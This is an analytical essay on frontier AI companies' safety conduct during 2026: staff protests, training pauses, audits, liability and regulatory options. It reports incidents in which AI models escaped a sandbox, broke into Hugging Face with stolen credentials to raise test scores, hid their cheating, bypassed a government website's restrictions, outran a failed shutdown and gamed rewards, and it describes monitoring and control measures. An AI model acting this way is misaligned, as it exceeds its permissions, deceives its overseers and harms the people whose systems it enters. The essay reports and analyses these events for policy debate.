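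CA23 predicts a lead of less than a month. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. To fit that into one month, AI systems would have to speed up the research by a factor of 12 to 24, and people would have to trust the results. A company that found the problem harder than expected would face enormous pressure to continue anyway.

The leaders can also use the time to build defences that will still work after the followers catch up. A software flaw stops being dangerous once people install the fix, so letting defenders use a new hacking model first has lasting value. Defences against disease take longer to build. Amodei suggests that governments promise in advance to buy protective equipment at a set price in an emergency, which would give suppliers a reason to stockpile it. A warning from a leading developer could start that work, but a few months is not long to build up a stockpile.

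Standards might last longer still. If Anthropic finds a cheap way to make models refuse dangerous requests and publishes it, a follower can adopt it without repeating the research, but only if it wants to. Zhipu could have copied other companies' safeguards, yet one of its models refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. Anthropic's recruits and customers presumably have less influence over a company in Beijing than over OpenAI. Standards will probably reach developers like Zhipu only if their government requires them or foreign customers insist on them.

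So the objection is correct about good conduct that is limited to the company itself. Leaders protect people for longer when they leave behind patched software, a cheap method or a law that also binds the developers behind them.

### Where does effort do more good?

People who accept all this may still disagree about where to put their effort, because the best choice depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Suppose a large campaign has a 2% chance of securing an effective ban, and the same effort spent on influencing the leading developers has a 25% chance of making them noticeably more careful. These figures, like the others in this table, are invented for illustration.

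| | Careful engineering is mostly enough (10% risk of extinction) | No known method would work (95% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a ban would remove | 8 points | 80 points |
| Expected benefit of campaigning for a ban | 0.16 points | 1.6 points |
| Risk that more careful leaders would remove | 2 points | 1 point |
| Expected benefit of influencing them | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |

Influence is three times as valuable as the ban campaign in the first case, but the campaign is more than six times as valuable in the second. Amodei and Yudkowsky could therefore agree that a ban is unlikely and still choose opposite strategies. Even in the first case, the campaign would be the better choice if its chance of success rose from 2% to 7%.

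Trying to influence the leading developers rarely rules out supporting a ban. A company that fears a ban has more reason to accept outside evaluators, and an engineer who would be a poor campaigner may be very good at finding flaws in models. The two efforts conflict mainly when influencing a company involves helping it stay ahead of its competitors, or when the company uses its reputation for safety to argue against a ban.

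### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

A company can use this argument to justify building something it considers dangerous. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. He isn't sure, but he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary.

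This is a reasonable demand. Someone who says they have no choice but to race should press harder than anyone for a way to end the race, and should be frank about the danger. Soares complains that when the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Amodei had previously put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10–25%.

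Any developer can also make this argument. Bengio (2026) observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally, and they can't all be right. Worse, the belief creates new competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares have heard people say that they were so afraid of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they had to found their own AI companies to beat him. If each founder enters the race to keep the technology from the previous one, the number of competitors grows, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having more teams usually leads to fewer precautions.

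Anthropic's critics made a version of this complaint on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center complained when announcing the statement that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The center also criticised Anthropic's record, accusing the company of weakening its own safety rules and lobbying against safety bills. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

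The complaint about investors identifies a real drawback of Amodei's strategy. A company that wants to lead has to raise huge sums, which it does by promising investors the capabilities it warns the public about. But the statement is poor evidence of support for a ban. Soares and several campaigners for a pause signed it, but so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories run or help to run companies in the same industry. The signatories agree that Anthropic shouldn't have so much power, but they don't propose an alternative.

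Anthropic's defenders might worry that the statement will drive recruits to less careful companies. But Amodei's theory depends on people rewarding companies for responsible conduct, and the reward gives companies little incentive to act responsibly if people never withdraw it.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Employees face a more personal version of this question. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener colleague will take the job and work faster. It seems better for the world if George accepts, but Williams thought this reasoning gave too little weight to George's convictions.

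The point about the keener colleague relies on replaceability. Suppose an engineer would speed up a company's work by 1% and the next-best candidate would speed it up by 0.9%. By taking the job, the engineer adds only 0.1%. But the same reasoning applies to the good that people do. A safety researcher who would cut the risk by 1%, and whose replacement would cut it by 0.9%, also makes a difference of only 0.1%. The case for joining is therefore strongest for someone who would do work that no likely replacement would do.

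Some philosophers think that taking part can be wrong even when it makes no difference. Christopher Kutz, who signed the statement against Anthropic, has argued that people who intentionally join in a collective wrong share responsibility for it. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many crews took part that no single one changed the outcome. On this view, an AI researcher can't escape blame by saying that someone else would have taken the job. The argument applies only if the joint project is wrong, which Amodei would deny. A researcher who joined to make the project safer also has a better defence than one who joined for the money.

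Bengio appealed to these employees in October 2026 in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He had made the mistake he warns against, because he needed to believe his work was harmless and so spent years playing down the arguments of colleagues who thought their field was building something unsafe. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

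Whether he is right about a particular job depends on what the company would do if nobody did the work. If the company would release the model anyway, a researcher who fixes a flaw makes the public safer. If the flaw would have stopped the release, fixing it speeds up the race, and the public is safer only if the researcher has really solved the problem.

Bengio also rejects the argument that America must build advanced AI before China does, because he thinks neither country is prepared to build it safely. That is a good reply if the main danger is losing control, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it. But Amodei also fears that an authoritarian government will build AI it can control and use it to dominate everyone else, and Bengio's reply doesn't address that.

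The most serious problem with Bengio's appeal is that the people most likely to answer it are the ones their colleagues most need to stay. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers worry about catastrophe. If 200 of them leave, and only a tenth of their replacements share the worry, the proportion falls from 30% to 12%, and the company may become more reckless. But 200 experienced researchers leaving together would be much harder to replace than one, and they could speak freely to voters and regulators. Coxon's resignation in September prompted Benton to explain his own departure sooner than he had planned.

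Where people go after they resign also matters. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is recruiting for LawZero, so he has his own interest in resignations. Benton chose METR, where he can examine several companies without depending on any of them for his salary.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a grantmaking foundation to help design Claude's character. He supports restraint in developing AI and thinks the danger is substantial, but he judged, with some uncertainty, that he might do the most good by working at Anthropic. The objection that someone else would have done the job anyway is weak in his case, because the choice of person could change how the model behaves. The decision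 would be harder to defend for an engineer whose main task was to make the next model more capable.

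## What has pressure on the leading developers achieved?

Staff are one of several groups that can press a frontier developer to be more careful.

| Who | How they could change a company's decisions | Why they might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign, refuse certain work, sign statements or warn outsiders | The company can replace or dismiss them |
| The public | Make politicians, customers and recruits demand more care | Attention fades, and few people vote on AI |
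| Customers | Switch to a rival, or write safety conditions into contracts | Most want whichever model works best |
| Investors | Attach conditions to their money | They usually want faster growth |
| Courts | Award damages, order changes and make companies hand over documents | Cases take years |
| Outside testers | Find and publish dangers that the company missed | They need permission to test unreleased models |
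| Governments | Block a release or make precautions compulsory | They may want their own companies to go faster |

Investors and governments have already used their power over the leading developers, though not always for the sake of safety. SoftBank made part of its 2025 investment in OpenAI conditional on a corporate restructuring, which OpenAI completed that October. In early summer 2026, the Trump administration restricted several new models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The administration published few rules for these decisions. If it can halt a product at such short notice, it could also demand better precautions.

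### Promises the companies made and changed

Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, setting out which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Anthropic released the first that September and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI followed in December with a 27-page document on how it would score each model's danger in several categories (Axios, *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

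At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below limits they would set themselves. The three leading developers had already published frameworks. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts the company's 2023 document towards its commitments. The summit probably had more effect on the companies trailing them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the next summit, and xAI released a draft. Nine companies eventually named capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

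Each company writes its own safety framework and can change it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject the group's advice. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish regular risk reports and might still delay development if it was in the lead and its executives thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, feared that without a fixed trigger the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

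Kaplan makes a good argument against a long halt by one company, but it is weaker against a halt of a few weeks to fix a specific safeguard. Competition was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, yet such a promise is most useful when competition makes pausing hard.

### The Hugging Face attack and the staff statement

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its models while testing their hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software, and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to get better scores on the test. Hugging Face contained the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own models until days later.

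OpenAI's framework required extra controls during development for any model at its highest danger level, "critical". Some outside experts thought the attack might have shown that OpenAI's models had reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this at the time, but it shut down the research system.

Employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, soon after the attack became public. They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

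By the end of the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, including 267 anonymous ones. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to an estimate Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also noticed that xAI was missing. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324 signatories. Many were senior, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

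Unusually for a staff protest, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Agreeing committed the companies to little, because the signatories had asked only the government to act. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

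Soares thought the statement was too soft. He compared its opening claim, that a much better future was possible but "not guaranteed", to engineers promising better commutes from a bridge that might well collapse. Mowshowitz replied that milder wording had attracted more signatures. The list of signatories is good evidence that senior people at rival companies are afraid of how fast AI research may accelerate, but weaker evidence that staff forced their employers to do anything.

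### Three pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work three times between July and October. Most of the restrictions affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success.

| Pause | What stopped | What had to happen before work restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
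| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; in-house ones briefly; riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, better sandboxes and, in some cases, human review |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Working fixes and further simulated attacks |

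OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the company's first pause. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other was that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous at hacking. Smaller training runs continued. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, they were expected to stop the activity that triggered it.

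Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also broken into real computer systems during tests, after an outside tester mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic later disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it too had paused some training, most of which had resumed by then.

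These pauses delayed the companies, but each company chose its own conditions for restarting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI's second pause supports his view. On 20 September, about a month after the company announced stronger safeguards, a research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training. In *Managing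 frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company said it now trained frontier models without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

### September's calls for a slowdown

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing its first pause. It had already concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for hacking (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*) and had added safeguards. Within a day of the release, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier developers in a letter to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

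Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Hubinger supported him and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The resignation set off a surge of public and congressional anger.

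Amodei published his call for an immediate slowdown four days later. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Coxon may have influenced the timing, but he didn't start the discussion. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist had written that no developer could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

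All three chief executives also had business reasons to agree. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk's company rents data centre capacity to Anthropic. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company without enough chips gives up less by slowing down. However, OpenAI also committed to an expensive delay when it said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

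The most concrete promise was to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic made it first. OpenAI followed, then started work with four outside groups on 16 November, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A joint slowdown has been harder to achieve. The chief executives' calls for one helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reported, because competitors normally may not agree to restrict what they produce. The government didn't help either, as Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

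OpenAI delayed one product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers had raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". This is the clearest case of staff changing a release. But OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump, when it had good reason to look careful.

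### The dismissals and California's lawsuit

OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

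Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company that gives evaluators access has to protect some secrets, and an employee might break a reasonable rule for a good reason. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other staff now hesitate to speak to evaluators, the evaluators will learn less, whatever OpenAI intended.

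On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The case is too recent to have changed much. It could expose internal documents and make careless testing more expensive. It could also make companies more secretive, because any incident they report voluntarily may become evidence against them.

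### Did AI development slow down?

The companies kept releasing better models after September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. On 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

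Measured capability did not slow either. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The two models were released 67 days apart, and at the earlier rate the record would have risen by about two and a half points in that time.

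Two models are too few to prove that progress sped up, and OpenAI's two training pauses were too short to show up clearly in the index. They lasted about 25 days in total, and even if all progress had stopped for that long, the score would have been only about one point lower. Much of the training behind November's models may also have happened before September, so the effects of a slowdown might not appear until 2027. Still, 25 days is only about 7% of a year, far less than the extra year or two Amodei wants.

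### How do the companies compare?

The security startup Gray Swan (December 2026) measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
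| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI did best a few months after the worst incident of the year. The work it did afterwards may have been effective, but Gray Swan's figures can't confirm this because they don't include its older models. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company that ran a million tasks like these would expect about 8,000 cases of cheating. Google's two models scored so differently that a single score for the whole company would mean little. xAI's model evidently wasn't well behaved, despite Musk's endorsement of a slowdown.

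The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their policies as well as their models. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies did worse. None of the eight companies scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it grades strictly, and these grades predate the events of 2026. But its ranking roughly matches Gray Swan's in rating the leading developers as more careful than xAI.

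### Which changes did pressure cause?

Changes required by law are the easiest to trace. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The restrictions on new models that summer also came directly from a government.

It is harder to say what caused the pauses, but the incidents explain them better than the staff statement does. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that the pauses were a success for the statement, but OpenAI had restricted its models immediately after the attack, before the statement appeared. Mowshowitz noted the day after the statement's publication that Altman had already spoken of a partial halt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an even earlier step, when the company suspended internal use of a model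 designed for long tasks because it misbehaved in ways that previous tests had missed.

Anthropic made some of its most expensive changes before any public incident. In February it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says it made these decisions because its own staff had found defects and security risks. This account supports Amodei's claim that careful people inside a company make a difference, but it is Anthropic's description of its own conduct, and the measures did not prevent the summer's incidents.

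Fear of losing staff probably played a part at OpenAI. Its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff had recently left. According to Axios, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. The planned share sales are a more ambiguous explanation, because investors don't want to buy into a company whose models attack other businesses but also don't want it to fall behind.

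Outside scrutiny seems to have mattered most when someone other than the developer discovered the problem. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, and within weeks OpenAI had disclosed the attack and restricted its research. In June, an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot. OpenAI may not have noticed that breach any sooner, but either way, the public would have learned of it earlier if an outsider had been watching.

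The companies have been less willing to accept rules they can't change. OpenAI has invited outside assessors in, but according to the New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, it has also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits, including one in Massachusetts. If audits were required by law, OpenAI could not decline to renew them, as it can with voluntary assessments.

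## What could governments require of the leading developers short of a ban?

A government can make safety measures compulsory without banning anything, so that companies can't drop them when they become inconvenient. The table lists nine possible requirements, roughly from the lightest to the strictest.

| Requirement | What a company must do | Whom it binds in December 2026 | What it leaves uncovered |
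|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety rules and test results | Large developers, under Californian and EU law | A company that admits a danger and carries on |
| Incident reporting | Tell officials about serious failures | The same | Failures the company never notices |
| Outside audits | Let an outsider check its controls | Six companies, voluntarily | Whatever the auditor doesn't see |
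| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | Dangers that evaluators report but can't stop |
| Liability | Pay for harm caused by carelessness | Everyone, under existing law | Harm too large for any company to pay for |
| Approval before release | Pass tests before selling a model | Nobody, by statute | Models used only inside the company |
| Training licences | Get permission before a large training run | Nobody | Advances that need little compute |
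| Limits on automated research | Wait before using a new model to build the next | Anthropic, voluntarily, for 14 days | Research done with older models |
| Power to order a pause | Stop when officials say so | Companies selling in the EU, in part | Developers in other countries |

Amodei has proposed most of these. His plan of September 2026 had three steps: every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he listed five principles for American law: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole frontier. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter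 post on the plan.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

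SB 53 lets each company choose its own precautions, so a developer could publish a framework that tolerates a lot of risk and still comply. The largest fine is $1 million, and Anthropic's share sale in November raised 81,000 times as much. The law therefore works mainly by giving voters, customers and journalists information to react to. Amodei now wants binding regulation, but he argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the law's approach was right in 2025, because nobody yet knew which dangers would appear or how to test for them, and detailed rules might have missed the real ones.

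SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The attack might still count under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualifies. A simpler rule would make companies report any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers.

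New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reports to 72 hours. Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, in 2026. Anthropic supported all three laws.

A company sells the same model in every state, so one strict state can in effect regulate the whole country. Many companies would prefer a federal law that overrides, or preempts, the state ones. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas. Mowshowitz, who quotes him, agrees about frontier dangers but would accept preemption on everyday matters such as deepfakes. Their case is stronger for now, because the three state laws are similar enough that a company can comply with all of them, and a weak federal law that cancelled them would leave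 the public less protected. Trump may veto whatever the new Congress passes, as a Columbia professor predicts in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models cover more models than California's, since they presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, a stronger power than SB 53 gives California. But the EU's rules apply only to models put on the European market, so the Commission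 has little power over an American developer's most capable model if the developer keeps it for its own researchers.

### Who hires the auditor?

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Each company promised four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The company will monitor its models during training and use, an internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will also assess the monitoring, and a committee of independent directors will make sure that problems get fixed.

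The Accord had no dates until December. Each company is now supposed to have its internal team, an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls by the end of that month. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

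The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Neither Amazon nor any Chinese company is among the six. Even so, the Accord commits Meta and xAI's owner to the same outside checks as Anthropic, which years of criticism had not achieved.

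A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. For a random half of the factories they studied, they assigned the pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Congress could copy this by letting a regulator assign AI auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Amodei's suggestion of private testers licensed by the government is weaker if developers can still choose among them, because testers will want repeat business.

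Embedded evaluators can see more than an auditor who visits. In Amodei's plan, they check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic and OpenAI have already let some in, and a law would prevent them from withdrawing that access. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. However, the Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. Embedded evaluators would likewise need a regulator able and willing to act on the dangers they find.

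### Liability

Under tort law, people can already sue a company whose carelessness harms them. Amodei wants Congress to keep this law in place, so that a developer would still be liable if it obeyed every AI regulation but failed to take reasonable care. Courts can apply the standard of reasonable care to dangers that no legislator thought of, and they don't need to understand a model in advance.

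The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $15 billion, so on financial grounds alone it wouldn't spend $20 billion to eliminate the risk. Nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed partly correcting this by making companies pay extra damages for small accidents that could have become catastrophes. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to pay far more for the attack on Hugging Face than the modest damage the attack caused.

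Liability also has little effect on developers with no assets in the country where the harm occurs. With an open-weight model, a court may struggle to decide who was at fault: the developer, the person who removed the safeguards or the criminal who used the model.

### Approval before release, or before training

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes treating frontier models like aircraft, which can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them. A government agency or licensed private tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons, escape control, or automate research that makes those dangers grow faster, and the government could then block its release. Officials could use this power only against those four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. These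 limits matter because the Trump administration restricted several models that summer under mostly unpublished rules. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration's executive order on reviewing frontier models only asks companies to cooperate.

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because one of the models involved was an unreleased research system. Amodei's November principles address this by requiring a company to assess the risks whenever it begins training a frontier model or using it internally. The government could block either, following a defined procedure "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", as Stanton quotes him.

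The FAA also shows the risk of relying on the industry's own experts. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to delegate. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, and an agency that spent a month reviewing each would need several teams of specialists who could earn far more at Google.

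Testing before release is especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. But an American agency can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one. It could bar American cloud companies from running the model, which would keep it away from many law-abiding businesses but not from criminals with their own hardware.

A licence for large training runs lets officials act earlier still, before a dangerous model exists. Sanders and Casar's bill would create a similar system, using charters. Through licensing, the government also learns who is training what. But licensing doesn't cover improvements that come from better algorithms or from further training of an existing model, unless the law includes them.

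### Would the rules protect the companies they bind?

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that restrictions on developing powerful models would leave a few companies and governments with full access to them, and so with enormous power over everyone else, who would get a limited version or nothing. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open, so that many people could study the models and build defences.

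Rules about use can deal with fraud or a biased hiring system, but they don't help much when a developer loses control of its own model, because nobody used the model to do the harm. Openness has also become riskier now that people can download models that can build cyberattacks. But Howard's concern about power is better justified in 2026 than in 2023. A licence that officials can grant or refuse as they like is a valuable favour, and the largest companies are best placed to win it. Under a fairer system, officials would publish the tests in advance and license any applicant that passed them.

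Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry ends up controlling the rules that bind it. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, suspects that Amodei's whole campaign is regulatory capture and calls "frontier" a word that "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf had a similar worry about rules that come from the leading company.

Whether a rule protects the established developers from competition depends on whom it burdens most. Testing and paperwork cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they favour the established developers unless small companies are exempt, as they would be under Amodei's principles. A limit on the most capable models burdens the leaders most, because it lets followers catch up. If it stopped every developer from advancing, however, the leaders could stay ahead indefinitely. Compulsory evaluators would let outsiders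 watch Anthropic too, so the company's support is no reason to reject them, but it is a good reason not to let the company choose them or set the thresholds.

### How would a speed limit on AI research work?

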